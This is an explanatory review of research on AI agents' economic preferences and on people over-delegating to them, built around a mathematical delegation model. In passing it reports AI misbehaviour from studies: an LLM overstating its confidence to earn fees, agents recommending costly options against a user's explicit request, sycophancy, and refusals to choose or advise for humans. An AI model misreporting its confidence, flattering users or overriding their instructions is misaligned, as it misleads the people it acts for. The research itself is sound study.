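People can think an AI is more rational than a human and also find that it agrees with them. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to divide a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. On seven-point scales, people rated the AI adviser as more rational than the human one (5.8 against 4.5) and more trustworthy (5.6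 against 4.4). They also rated it as more sycophantic, meaning that it went along with their initial opinion (5.7 against 4.8). Average donations did not differ significantly between the three groups.

The ratings came after the conversation, so they don't reflect stereotypes alone. The AI wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with about 65 for the human advisers, and justified its recommendations far more often. A person could reasonably have found the AI more rational on that evidence alone.

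The AI's agreeableness may matter more for projection. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, when it named an amount, it suggested £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. People who know AI only from such conversations have seen it adapt to them, and could easily conclude that it shares their tastes. This might be one source of self-projection, but nobody has tested it, and He and colleagues found no sign that self-projection depends much on how often people use AI.

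Arithmetically, the two accounts are easy to combine. Suppose a person's prediction is a weighted average of her own choice and her picture of how a machine chooses:

predicted AI choice = ρ × (own choice) + (1 − ρ) × (picture of the machine)

This has the same form as Hsee and Weber's explanation of how people predict a stranger's risk-taking, except that people's picture of the machine replaces risk neutrality. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both imagine that a machine would put 90% into shares, and ρ is 0.3. Ruth, who would choose 80%, predicts 87%, and Daniel, who would choose 20%, predicts 69%. The stereotype raises both predictions above their own choices, while self-projection keeps the predictions 18 points apart. The agent actually puts in 70%, so Daniel's false belief about machines would happen to make his prediction nearly correct.

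We can work out how He and colleagues' participants pictured the machine by applying this formula to the published averages and slopes. The table compares that picture with a stereotypical machine that maximises the average payoff, values later payments as much as immediate ones, splits money equally and defects because defecting always pays more.

| Task | Average own choice | Implied picture of the AI | Stereotypical machine | Middle of the scale |
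|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wager from 100 | 32 | 39 | 100 | 50 |
| Wager from 200 | 92 | 101 | 200 | 100 |
| Later payment | 300 | 267 | just over 150 | 275 |
| Gift from 100 | 27 | 34 | 50 | 50 |
| Cooperation | 57% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

In every row, the implied picture differs from the average human choice in the direction of the stereotype, but by only 8% to 30% of the distance between that choice and the stereotype. Even this may exaggerate the stereotype's influence, because in three of the five rows the implied picture is also close to the middle of the scale, and people predicted larger gifts than their own from other humans too.

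The stereotype account therefore works best when people compare an AI with a human side by side, or rate it on a general trait such as rationality. It also seems to require that people can work out what a rational machine would do, as some students in the guessing game could. Projection works better when people have to put a number on a choice that depends on taste, as Daniel does when he guesses what his agent will do with his savings. He may well believe that his agent is more rational than he is, but that belief will do little to change his prediction unless he also works out that a rational investor with no fear of losses would buy far more shares than he would.

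## What AI agents choose when they act for someone

Daniel's mistaken guess about his agent harms him only to the extent that the agent's choice differs from it, and the 70% in shares was invented. The real choices described so far came from GPT-4o and three other models from early 2025. Researchers have since tested dozens more, including models released in 2026, and found no single pattern in how AI agents choose.

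### Measuring a model's preferences

Economists say that an LLM has a preference if its choices follow a regular pattern, whether or not it wants anything. A model's replies vary, so researchers ask the same question many times, often 50 or 100, and count how often each answer comes up.

Researchers usually measure risk preferences by finding the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a chooser values as much as a gamble. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, worth 10 tokens on average, and a sure amount of between 5 and 15 tokens. A model that gambles when the sure amount is 7 but not when it is 8 has a certainty equivalent of about 7.5, so it is risk-averse. A risk-neutral model gambles when the sure amount is 9 but takes the sure amount at 10, which gives a certainty equivalent of 9.5.

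Researchers can also fit a utility function, a formula that gives each option a score and predicts that the model will tend to choose the higher one. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between pairs of investment portfolios, and fitted

score = expected return − β × (standard deviation² + expected return²)

where a larger β means more aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β between 0.003 and 0.011. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and a safer one has 6% and 15%. GPT-4o, with a β of 0.007, scores the first at 3.0 and the second at 4.2, so it leans towards the safer one. GPT-4o mini, with a β of 0.004, scores them at 6.0 and 5.0 and leans the other way. The fitted formula also allows for randomness, and in this example each model would choose its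 higher-scoring portfolio only about 60% of the time. Two people with the same model and the same question could easily end up with different investments.

A formula like this means little if the choices behind it are inconsistent, so Buchanan and Foster tested for that too. The models never favoured a portfolio with both a lower return and more risk, and they rarely made circular choices (A over B, B over C and C over A). But when both portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one position on the list. Adding an obviously inferior third portfolio also changed how strongly they favoured one of the original two.

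Even a consistent pattern in one task may not carry over to another. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) tested 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and analysed the 29 that were competent and steady enough. Models that gave bolder answers in a personality survey also gave riskier advice on dilemmas that people had written about their own lives, such as whether to change careers, but choices between lotteries did not predict this advice. Claude Opus 5, for instance, rated itself fairly likely to go whitewater rafting, but chose a sure $30,000 over a 1% chance of $10 million, which is worth $100,000 on average.

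### How models share money

A model's generosity depends heavily on the role that researchers give it. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model played a dictator game about 120 times. In some prompts it advised "Player A", who had to divide the money. In others it played Player A or was addressed directly as the person dividing the money. The table shows the share of the pot offered to the other player, calculated from the published regressions for prompts that did not ask for a justification.

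| Model | Advising Player A | Taking the part of Player A | Addressed directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
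| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

Cook and colleagues' conclusion that most models favour nearly equal splits holds when the models play as Player A, but not when they give advice. Advising is closer to what an agent does when it acts for someone. Five of the ten models advised giving away almost nothing, and the other five suggested between 30% and 53%. The Americans in He and colleagues' experiment gave about 27%, and only Phi 4 Reasoning came within five percentage points of that. Asking a chatbot how generous it would be is therefore a poor way to find out how it will handle someone else's money.

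To estimate the models' dislike of inequality, the researchers fitted another utility function. For a player who gives away a share *p* of no more than half the pot, it is

utility = (1 − *p*) − *g* × (1 − 2*p*)

The first part is what the player keeps, and the second is a penalty for ending up with more than the other person. Giving away one more percentage point costs the player one point but narrows the gap by two. If *g* is above 0.5, the player does best by giving half, and if it is below 0.5, by keeping everything. The estimates of *g* are between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight models and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick, while typical human estimates are between 0.4 and 0.5. (Gemma 3 always offered nothing, which left no variation to fit.)

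Some of this generosity may come from economics papers in the models' training data. Phi 4's explanation for offering 40% was that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. That is a good reason in the ultimatum game, but in this game Player A keeps the whole pot if the offer is rejected, so Player A doesn't need it to be accepted.

Cook and colleagues tried three ways of changing the models' choices. Reframing the problem, for example as an exchange of currency, made the models keep more for themselves. Telling them to answer as one of 60 fictional Americans, such as a 54-year-old secretary with an occasional competitive streak, had less effect. The third method used control vectors, which push a model towards a chosen concept by changing the numbers inside its network as it computes an answer. These reliably made the models more self-interested. Anyone who writes instructions for an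 agent can reframe a problem or assign a persona, perhaps without meaning to, but using control vectors requires access to the model's internals.

Generosity in a dictator game may also be a poor guide to behaviour in games where both sides make choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models put more weight on a partner's payoff in simple allocation tasks than in strategic games. This fits GPT-4o's behaviour in early 2025, when it gave away nearly half the pot in the dictator game but almost always defected in the prisoner's dilemma. Unlike the Federal Reserve paper, the 2026 paper found almost no concern about inequality in either setting, so why the models are generous is still disputed.

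### Caution from training, boldness from arithmetic

Developers train models to be harmless, helpful and honest, a process known as alignment, and this can make them more cautious with money. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave 50 models five risk tasks, each repeated 100 times, then trained five of the models on ethical examples. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score lowered its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%, and the caution persisted even when the researchers told the model to enjoy taking risks. In an earlier version of the work, *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024), most of a small Mistral model's answers described it as risk-neutral before this training, while 98% described it as risk-averse after training in all three qualities. The trained model also moved money from a share fund into government bonds.

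Newer models have become less cautious in simple gambles, although this evidence might suggest the opposite. Mikaelson and colleagues found that the certainty equivalent of OpenAI's full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which is almost exactly risk-neutral. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) shows a similar contrast. GPT-5.2 gambled 99% of the time when the gamble had the higher average payoff and 3% when it had the lower one, compared with 83% and 54% for the older GPT-4o mini.

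Reasoning before answering explains part of this change. Older models came closer to risk neutrality when researchers asked them to explain their thinking first, which gave them a chance to calculate the average payoff. But most older models could already calculate it. Mikaelson and colleagues had two other LLMs classify the models' written explanations, and found that older models often calculated the average correctly but then chose differently because of the circumstances. Newer models usually choose based on the average. Among choices that maximised the average, the share whose explanations ignored the circumstances altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. These explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

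Fish and colleagues likewise found that models often treat lotteries with a $10 prize as maths problems, and that differences between models appeared only with prizes of at least $1,000. The 100-token wager that people tried to predict was worth only a few cents. A model that maximised the average payoff would stake all 100 tokens. People predicted 36.5 on average, which was too high for GPT-4o but would be more than 60 tokens too low for such a model.

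The newer models differ more when they choose for someone else. Mikaelson and colleagues asked nine models to choose for themselves and for a human whose preferences they had to estimate. The table gives the models' certainty equivalents for the gamble worth 10 tokens.

| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
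| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 |

Five of the models (Kimi, Opus, GLM, Gemini and Llama) were reliably more cautious when choosing for a human. The other four showed no reliable difference, although the prompt asked them to consider what the person would want. Claude Opus 5.5, analysed separately, refused to choose for a human in 69% of attempts.

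Investment was an exception to the general trend towards risk neutrality. In one of 13 more realistic scenarios, the model managed a pension fund for teachers and had to choose between a steady return and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were close to risk-neutral in nearly every other scenario but strongly risk-averse in this one. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the 13. In its answer about the pension fund, it wrote that the gamble had the higher average return but that teachers could not easily recover from a shortfall.

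Models have therefore moved towards maximising the average payoff in simple gambles, but not in every kind of decision. They haven't converged on the human average either. Fish and colleagues compared their 29 models with 547 people and found that the models were slightly more risk-averse overall and differed less from one another than the people did. Ruth and Daniel may well differ from each other more than two typical models do.

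There is less evidence on patience, which neither Mikaelson and colleagues nor Fish and colleagues measured. GPT-4o was much more patient than people in the token task, but *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Goli and Singh in which LLMs were less patient than humans. Cook and colleagues inferred patience from a simulated job search, in which the model had to accept a wage offer or wait for a better one. Its choices were less consistent than in the dictator game. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen altered models' internal states to make them more willing to take risks. The models also became more patient, but their generosity changed only slightly.

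### When a preference affects what an agent does

A preference that appears in a test might still have no effect on an agent's work. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a study of this question by Slama, Souly and colleagues, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They examined the preferences of five unnamed leading models among 72 possible donation recipients. Each model compared the recipients in pairs and also ranked 36 of them directly. The two methods gave almost the same order, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

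The models' preferences strongly influenced their advice. When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to support, the recommendations correlated with the model's own ranking at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to distribute, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. All five models were also more likely to refuse to give advice when the question involved recipients they ranked low. Nobody had told the models to act on their preferences, although the question about pairs described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged them to do so.

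How well the models worked depended much less on who would benefit. Slama and colleagues gave them reading-comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate when a favoured recipient stood to gain, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. The effects were below one percentage point. In longer tasks that required tools such as web search, the researchers found no effect, but they tested only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect.

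Other studies of models' effort have conflicting results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also reports a gap between the preferences of recent models and their behaviour. By contrast, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the donation.

The result on advice is probably more important for a principal. An agent's tastes have little room to affect its answer to a factual question, but if she asks it to choose a charity and doesn't say what she cares about, its tastes may determine where her money goes.

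### A target that moves

To predict what an AI agent will choose, people need to know which model it uses, and even that may not be enough. Ouyang and colleagues found that models from the same family can differ sharply in how much risk they take. They warn that a developer could change a model's behaviour in an update that users never hear about. Even if Daniel had correctly learned that his agent would put 70% into shares, an update could suddenly make his belief wrong.

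Small changes in presentation affect some models' choices and barely affect others'. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent for the 20-token gamble shifted by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or one at a time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, none of the reported changes in wording, order or format moved the certainty equivalent by more than 0.2 tokens. The most extreme case was Claude Opus 5.5, which refused a question about how much autonomy an AI should have 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

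Testing an agent with a small sum can also mislead. Mikaelson and colleagues varied the average value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of the average payoff to avoid risk at the low end and about 15% at the high end. GPT-5.6 Sol went from roughly zero to 8%. A principal who wants an agent that takes risks could test one of these models with a few dollars, be satisfied, and then find it too cautious with her savings.

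This variation complicates the earlier model of projection, which treats the AI's choice as one fixed number. A principal needs to predict what her version of the AI would choose, given her instructions and the amount at stake. If she doesn't know which version she has, she would do better to predict a range. Even a wide range would not justify projecting her own preferences onto the AI, because her liking for shares is little evidence of which version she has.

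Some of the newer models are easier to predict than people when the choice is a small gamble. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always takes the option with the higher average payoff, so someone who knows this can forecast its choice by calculating the averages, without knowing anything about its "personality". Daniel could not safely use that rule for his savings, because the same model became cautious when investing.

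## How a mistaken belief leads to a mistaken delegation

A wrong guess about an agent does no harm if a correct guess would have led to the same decision. Daniel expects his agent to put 46% of his savings into shares, but it will put in 70%. If he would keep the decision for himself either way, his 24-point mistake does him no harm. To work out when such mistakes matter, He and colleagues built a small mathematical model of a person who can make a decision or leave it to an AI.

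### Three ways to decide

In the model, a person's best action is ω + θ, where ω depends on the problem and θ depends on the person. When a charity asks for a donation, ω is how much more or less than usual an average person should give to this charity, and θ is how much more or less than average this donor likes to give. The donor knows θ but would have to read the charity's accounts to learn ω. Both follow bell curves centred on zero, so a typical problem has ω = 0 and a typical person has θ = 0.

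Her loss is the square of the distance between her action and the best one, so she loses four times as much from a miss of 2 as from a miss of 1. She can avoid all effort by acting by default, treating the problem as typical and choosing θ. She then misses by ω, and her average loss is the variance of ω, written σ². She can also learn ω and choose perfectly, in which case her only loss is the effort of attention, written *c*.

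Her third option is to delegate. The AI has full information about ω and chooses ω + *b*(ω), whoever it is acting for. Its bias, *b*(ω), is the difference between its choice and the best choice for an average person. Delegating takes no effort, but the AI's choice differs from her best action by *b*(ω) − θ.

She decides according to what she thinks the AI will do. With *r* as the fraction of the bias she notices and ρ as the strength of her self-projection, she expects it to choose ω + *r* × *b*(ω) + ρθ. Subtracting her best action gives the miss she expects:

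expected miss = *r* × *b*(ω) − (1 − ρ) × θ

Suppose the AI's bias is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and averages zero across problems. Squaring the expected miss and averaging it then gives a simple rule. She delegates if

*r*² × (average of *b*²) + (1 − ρ)² × θ² < the smaller of σ² and *c*

A person with correct beliefs has *r* = 1 and ρ = 0, so she compares the average of *b*² plus θ² with the same two alternatives. Both kinds of projection make the left side of this comparison smaller and don't change the right side. Under this rule, a person who projects therefore delegates in every case where she should and also in some where she shouldn't, which is over-delegation.

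### When a better-aligned agent does more harm

To isolate anthropomorphic projection, suppose that everyone has the same taste (θ = 0), the default loss σ² is 1, and the AI has the same bias in every problem. The principal notices half of that bias, so *r* = 0.5.

If the bias is 2.1, she expects a miss of 1.05 and a loss of 1.10. Acting by default loses only 1, so she never delegates. Then the developer reduces the bias to 1.9. She now expects a miss of 0.95 and a loss of 0.90, so she delegates whenever the effort of paying attention would outweigh a loss of 0.90. Her true loss from delegating is 1.9², or 3.61. She is worse off because she has started to use the AI, even though it has improved on every problem.

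The size of the loss depends on how often attention takes a lot of effort. The table shows average losses if that effort is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, an invented range.

| AI's bias | Delegates when *c* exceeds | Her average loss | Average loss with correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | never | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.9 | 0.90 | 2.18 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 1.70 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
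| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Without the AI, she would lose 0.75 on average. In this example, having the AI makes her better off only if the bias is below about 0.91. When the bias is small, her mistaken belief hardly matters. With a bias of 0.5, she delegates too readily but loses only 0.25 when she does.

Better alignment can't do this kind of harm to someone with correct beliefs. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) proves that a more misaligned agent never raises the payoff of a principal who delegates optimally. According to He and colleagues, better alignment also can't harm someone who follows a fixed rule, even a foolish one, such as always delegating when attention costs more than 0.5. For a given pattern of use, a less biased AI is always better, so the loss comes entirely from the change in how often the person uses it.

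When people notice only a fraction *r* of an agent's bias, they will accept an agent whose true loss is up to 1/*r*² times the default loss. That limit is 4 times the default loss when *r* is 0.5 and 25 times when *r* is 0.2, which is roughly the highest *r* measured for GPT-4o. These are upper limits, and nobody has measured how large GPT-4o's bias is compared with what people lose by acting without thinking.

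### When an unusual taste protects people

Now suppose the AI has no bias and always does what would suit an average person. Anthropomorphic projection then has no effect, because there is no difference to overlook. But people's tastes differ, and they project with ρ = 0.4, which is within the range of the measured slopes. The default loss is still 1.

A person with θ = 1.5 would miss by 1.5 and lose 2.25 if she delegated. But she thinks the AI will go 40% of the way towards her taste, so she expects to miss by 0.9 and lose 0.81. She delegates whenever the effort of attending to the choice is worse than a loss of 0.81. Someone with a slightly more unusual taste, θ = 1.7, expects to miss by 1.02 and lose 1.04. He never delegates, so he loses at most 1.

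The people at θ = 1.5 and θ = 1.7 would both be right to refuse. The person at 1.7 also overestimates the AI's fit, but his taste is so far from the average that he refuses anyway. The dividing line between delegating and refusing is σ/(1 − ρ), or 1.67 in this example, and people just below it make the mistakes with the largest losses. With the same invented attention costs as before, the person at 1.5 loses 1.50 on average and the person at 1.7 loses 0.75.

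People whose tastes are unusual enough never delegate, so the AI neither harms nor helps them. The person with θ = 1.7 is exactly as well off as he would be without the AI, while people close to the average gain from having it. If tastes vary as much as problems do (a standard deviation of 1 for both), 68% of people are close enough to the average that they should sometimes delegate. Another 22% should never delegate but sometimes do, and the remaining 10% or so rightly never delegate.

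### How much depends on the assumptions

This model predicts over-delegation, but the experiment could not show it because participants were never able to delegate a choice. The April 2026 version of the paper by He and colleagues still derives over-delegation without measuring it.

The evidence is better for the step from belief to delegation. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, participants who thought the AI was more accurate were more likely to hand over a task. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, 82% chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. But the first result is about an AI's ability and the second is about a choice between two agents, and neither shows that people delegate a choice they should have kept.

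The model also assumes that people are sure of their beliefs about the AI, but uncertainty raises the expected squared loss. If the principal who faces a bias of 1.9 and expects 0.95 treats 0.95 as only a best guess, with a standard deviation of 0.5, her expected loss is 0.95² + 0.5² = 1.15, and she refuses to delegate. A standard deviation of a third would be enough to make her refuse. The participants gave a single prediction for each task and did not say how confident they were, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether doubt would have stopped them from delegating.

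The squared loss also makes the harm look larger. If the loss were the distance from the target rather than its square, the default loss would be 0.80. The same principal would refuse an AI with a bias of 1.7 and accept one with a bias of 1.5, so better alignment would still hurt her. But her true loss would be about twice the default loss instead of nearly four times.

In both worked cases, a person who gives the problem her attention understands it as well as the AI does, so the AI saves her effort but has no advantage in skill. In the general version of the model, her attention gives her only a noisy estimate of ω. If the noise has a variance of 1, like ω itself, she still loses 0.5 after giving the problem her attention, on top of the effort. An AI with a bias of 0.6 loses only 0.36, so she should delegate even when attention takes no effort. She does delegate, just as she would if her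 belief about the AI were correct.

With a badly biased AI, however, the principal's own lack of skill makes mistaken delegation more frequent, because paying attention is now a worse alternative. When the bias is 1.9, she delegates if attention costs more than 0.40, compared with 0.90 previously. Her true loss is still 3.61, and she could still have lost only 1 by acting by default.

### Checking what the agent does

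In the model, the AI's choice takes effect immediately. If the AI showed the principal its plan first, she still wouldn't know ω, but she could correct for the bias she knows about.

Suppose she can adjust the plan without effort. She notices only 0.95 of the 1.9 bias, so she subtracts that and ends up 0.95 away from her best action. Her loss falls from 3.61 to 0.90. The person with θ = 1.5 and the unbiased AI thinks the plan already includes 0.6 of her taste, so she adds only the other 0.9. She misses her best action by 0.6 and loses 0.36 instead of 2.25. Editing the plan removes most of the harm in these two cases even though neither person's beliefs have improved, but this benefit would disappear if people approved plans without looking at them.

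People could also learn from an agent's results, but only on the tasks they delegate. Someone who wrongly decides not to delegate a task never sees what the agent would have done. The agent could help by predicting how well it would do, if the person could believe the prediction.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can complete a task herself, which takes effort but always works, or delegate it to an AI that may fail, for a fee that burdens her less than the effort would. If success is worth 10 to her, avoiding the effort is worth 4 and the fee is 1, she should delegate when the AI's chance of success is above 70%. The AI reports high or low confidence before she decides, and if she delegates, it earns the fee whether or not it succeeds.

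Honest reporting provably cannot last when the AI tries to maximise its fees. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck when the AI failed after a confident one, so the AI could overstate its confidence on a hard task without harming its reputation.

Arghal and colleagues also put an LLM in the AI's position and told it its true chance of success, so it did not have to estimate its own ability. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that such reports eliminate 68% of the gains from delegation. Even a user who fully understood how the model reports could recover only 29% of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. Their tasks have right answers, unlike decisions about Daniel's savings. But an agent that earns money each time someone uses it would have a similar incentive to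 exaggerate how well it fits its user's tastes, and that claim would be harder to check.

### When projection makes an agent look worse

In the worked cases so far, projection has only made the AI seem closer to the principal than it is, because each case has either a bias or a difference in taste, but not both. When an AI's bias usually goes in one direction, a principal whose taste leans the same way can perceive a difference between themselves and the AI that doesn't exist.

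Ruth is such a person. Suppose that in an ordinary market the average person would do best with 50% in shares, and that market conditions move this figure up or down with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Ruth always wants 30 points more than the average person and Daniel 30 points less, while the agent always chooses 20 points more. (The example ignores the fact that a share can't exceed 100%.) With the values used earlier, *r* = 0.25 and ρ = 0.3, their beliefs look like this:

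| | Expected miss | True miss | Expected loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 16 points | 10 points | 256 | 100 |
| Daniel | 26 points | 50 points | 676 | 2,500 |

Daniel and Ruth would each lose 900 by acting by default. Daniel over-delegates. He uses the agent whenever reading about the market would cost him more than 676, and loses 2,500 when he does. The same agent and the same two biases lead Ruth to under-delegate. If reading would cost her 200, she does it, although the agent would have lost her only 100.

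The general formula by He and colleagues covers cases like Ruth's, which may be common, but their propositions exclude them. Someone whose taste exactly matches the AI's bias would lose nothing by delegating, yet she would see a gap equal to 1 − *r* − ρ times the bias. She would see no gap only if *r* and ρ added up to 1, and in the experiment their sum was between 0.28 and 0.60. On those figures, the people best suited to GPT-4o would have thought that it missed their preferences by 40% to 72% of its bias.

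People can also expect an AI to differ from them when it behaves much like the average human. In the wager with a 35% chance of winning, participants on average expected the AI to stake more than they did. Gemini 1.5 Flash staked almost exactly the same amount as they did, so it would have been a better delegate for a typical participant than she thought. The model excludes such errors by requiring *r* to be between 0 and 1.

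### An agent that follows its principal part of the way

The model's AI ignores the principal's taste completely, but a personalised agent does not. The following extension is new and does not come from the paper by He and colleagues. Suppose that the agent follows its principal's taste with weight π, so that it chooses

ω + *b*(ω) + π × θ

At π = 0 the agent treats everyone alike, and at π = 1 it follows each person's taste fully. The principal's belief is the same as before. If the agent has no other bias, its choice actually misses her taste by (1 − π)θ, while she expects it to miss by (1 − ρ)θ, so her mistake depends on whether ρ is larger or smaller than π. The table shows the results for the person with θ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.4, who expects to lose 0.81 whatever π is.

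| Weight on her taste (π) | True loss | Should delegate when *c* exceeds | Delegates when *c* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | never | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 1.44 | never | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

When the agent follows her more than she expects, she uses attention that she doesn't need to. Her more unusual neighbour, with θ = 1.7, does worse. His unusual taste gave him good reason to refuse an impersonal agent, but it now leads him to refuse a good one as well. He would lose only 0.26 by using an agent with π = 0.7, and he loses up to 1 by deciding for himself.

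A person who learns that an agent has read her past choices will probably expect it to follow her taste more closely, so ρ is unlikely to stay at 0.4. Whether she then over-delegates depends on whether her expectation rises more than the weight the agent actually gives her taste.

For a personalised agent, He and colleagues instead suggest reading θ as the part of a person's taste that the agent has missed. For example, Daniel's agent may account for his caution but not the money he needs for a new roof next spring. If Daniel assumes that it has allowed for the roof, he over-delegates just as before. They think such projection is likely because people project their present tastes even onto their past and future selves, and because those tastes may depend on circumstances that an AI cannot observe. This reading assumes that Daniel judges the rest of the personalisation correctly, though the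 weight π does not specify whether he does.

Personalisation can also be inaccurate without being too weak. *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) represents a personality as a point in a many-dimensional space, and a person's AI clone as that point plus random error. In its model of people looking for a partner or an employee, these errors make searching an unlimited number of clones worse than meeting two people at random when personality has enough dimensions. In the extension, random error adds its variance to the true loss. If the agent with π = 0.7 also made errors with a standard deviation of 0.78, the person with θ = 1.5 would lose 0.81, as she expected.

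An agent may even let what it knows about its user override what the user asked for. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave 13 models access to the profiles and emails of invented users who needed a flight, health insurance or a graduate programme. Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users than to others who made the same request. With Claude Opus 4.8, the difference averaged $198 for a flight. Wealthier people may well want better seats, but some models continued to do this when the user explicitly asked for the cheapest option. One agent found three emails about finance and recommended a $601 business-class ticket to someone who had asked for the most affordable fare, although a $91 ticket was available. Someone who assumes that an agent knows what they want because it has read their emails would be wrong in such a case.

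### When it is reasonable to use a misaligned agent

Delegating to an agent with different tastes can be reasonable. In the model by He and colleagues, a person with correct beliefs accepts an imperfect AI if its mismatch with her tastes would hurt her less than ignorance or effort would. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, develop this idea for a principal who is uncertain about both an agent's values and its knowledge. They point out that people already hire financial advisers despite fees they would rather not pay.

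Their account distinguishes trusting an agent with every possible decision from trusting it with decisions of a particular kind. Trusting it with every decision is reasonable only if the principal would agree with its ranking of any two actions once she learned exactly what it believes and values. Otherwise someone could construct a decision in which the agent picks the option she likes less. For a limited set of decisions, she can accept disagreement as long as the agent does better on average. That depends on how accurate its beliefs are, how close its values are to hers, and its reach (the options it has that she lacks).

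In one of their examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice can open it and take what is inside, or leave it and get nothing. Opening is worth 2 on average, so if she decides for herself, she opens it. She can also let Bob decide. He would first learn one of the two values that are not in the box, but he also gets a private bonus of 4 or a penalty of 3 from opening, with equal probability. If Bob shared Alice's preferences, delegating to him would raise her average payoff from 2.00 to 2.33. His private interest lowers it to 1.92, so she does slightly better by deciding for herself. If Bob were slightly better informed or had a smaller private interest, she should delegate to him.

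In a second example, the box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225. Alice would never open it, because it loses 12.50 on average. Bob again learns one value that isn't in the box. He values a sum by its square root, so a gain of 225 counts as 15 and a loss of 400 as −20. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should delegate even if she pays Bob $50, because his aversion to risk protects her from the large loss.

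The example supports their general point, but the fee is too high. Bob's decisions, as listed in a longer version by Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), earn Alice $22.92 on average before the fee. She should therefore pay him no more than that, and at $50 she loses $27.08. Bob's attitude to risk does not protect her, because square roots shrink large losses as well as large gains. When he learns that the box does not contain 25, he opens it, although a Bob with Alice's values would not. A Bob with her values would earn her $29.17, so the difference in values costs her $6.25, but Bob's knowledge more than makes up for that loss.

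In the third example, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice but greater reach. Alice can choose among three boxes worth 0.67 to her on average. Bob can also choose from two better ones, which raises the average to 1.90. She would gain by using him even if he kept 1 for himself. An agent that can compare hundreds of funds in a minute has a similar advantage over Daniel.

A principal can use this account to work out what to do given her beliefs about the agent, but not to check whether those beliefs are right. Daniel could follow it perfectly, weighing the agent's knowledge against the difference in taste, and still delegate too much because he thinks the difference is half its real size. His savings would then be at more risk than he wanted.

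Someone who doubts her beliefs can limit what the agent controls. Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study this in *Friend or Foe* for an AI that may be perfectly helpful or actively hostile. In their example, a doctor knows that 25% of patients need a treatment but not which ones. If she gives the AI only information that separates 1% of the patients from the rest, the AI can cause her to treat at most that 1% wrongly. Letting it influence more patients raises both the possible benefit and the possible harm.

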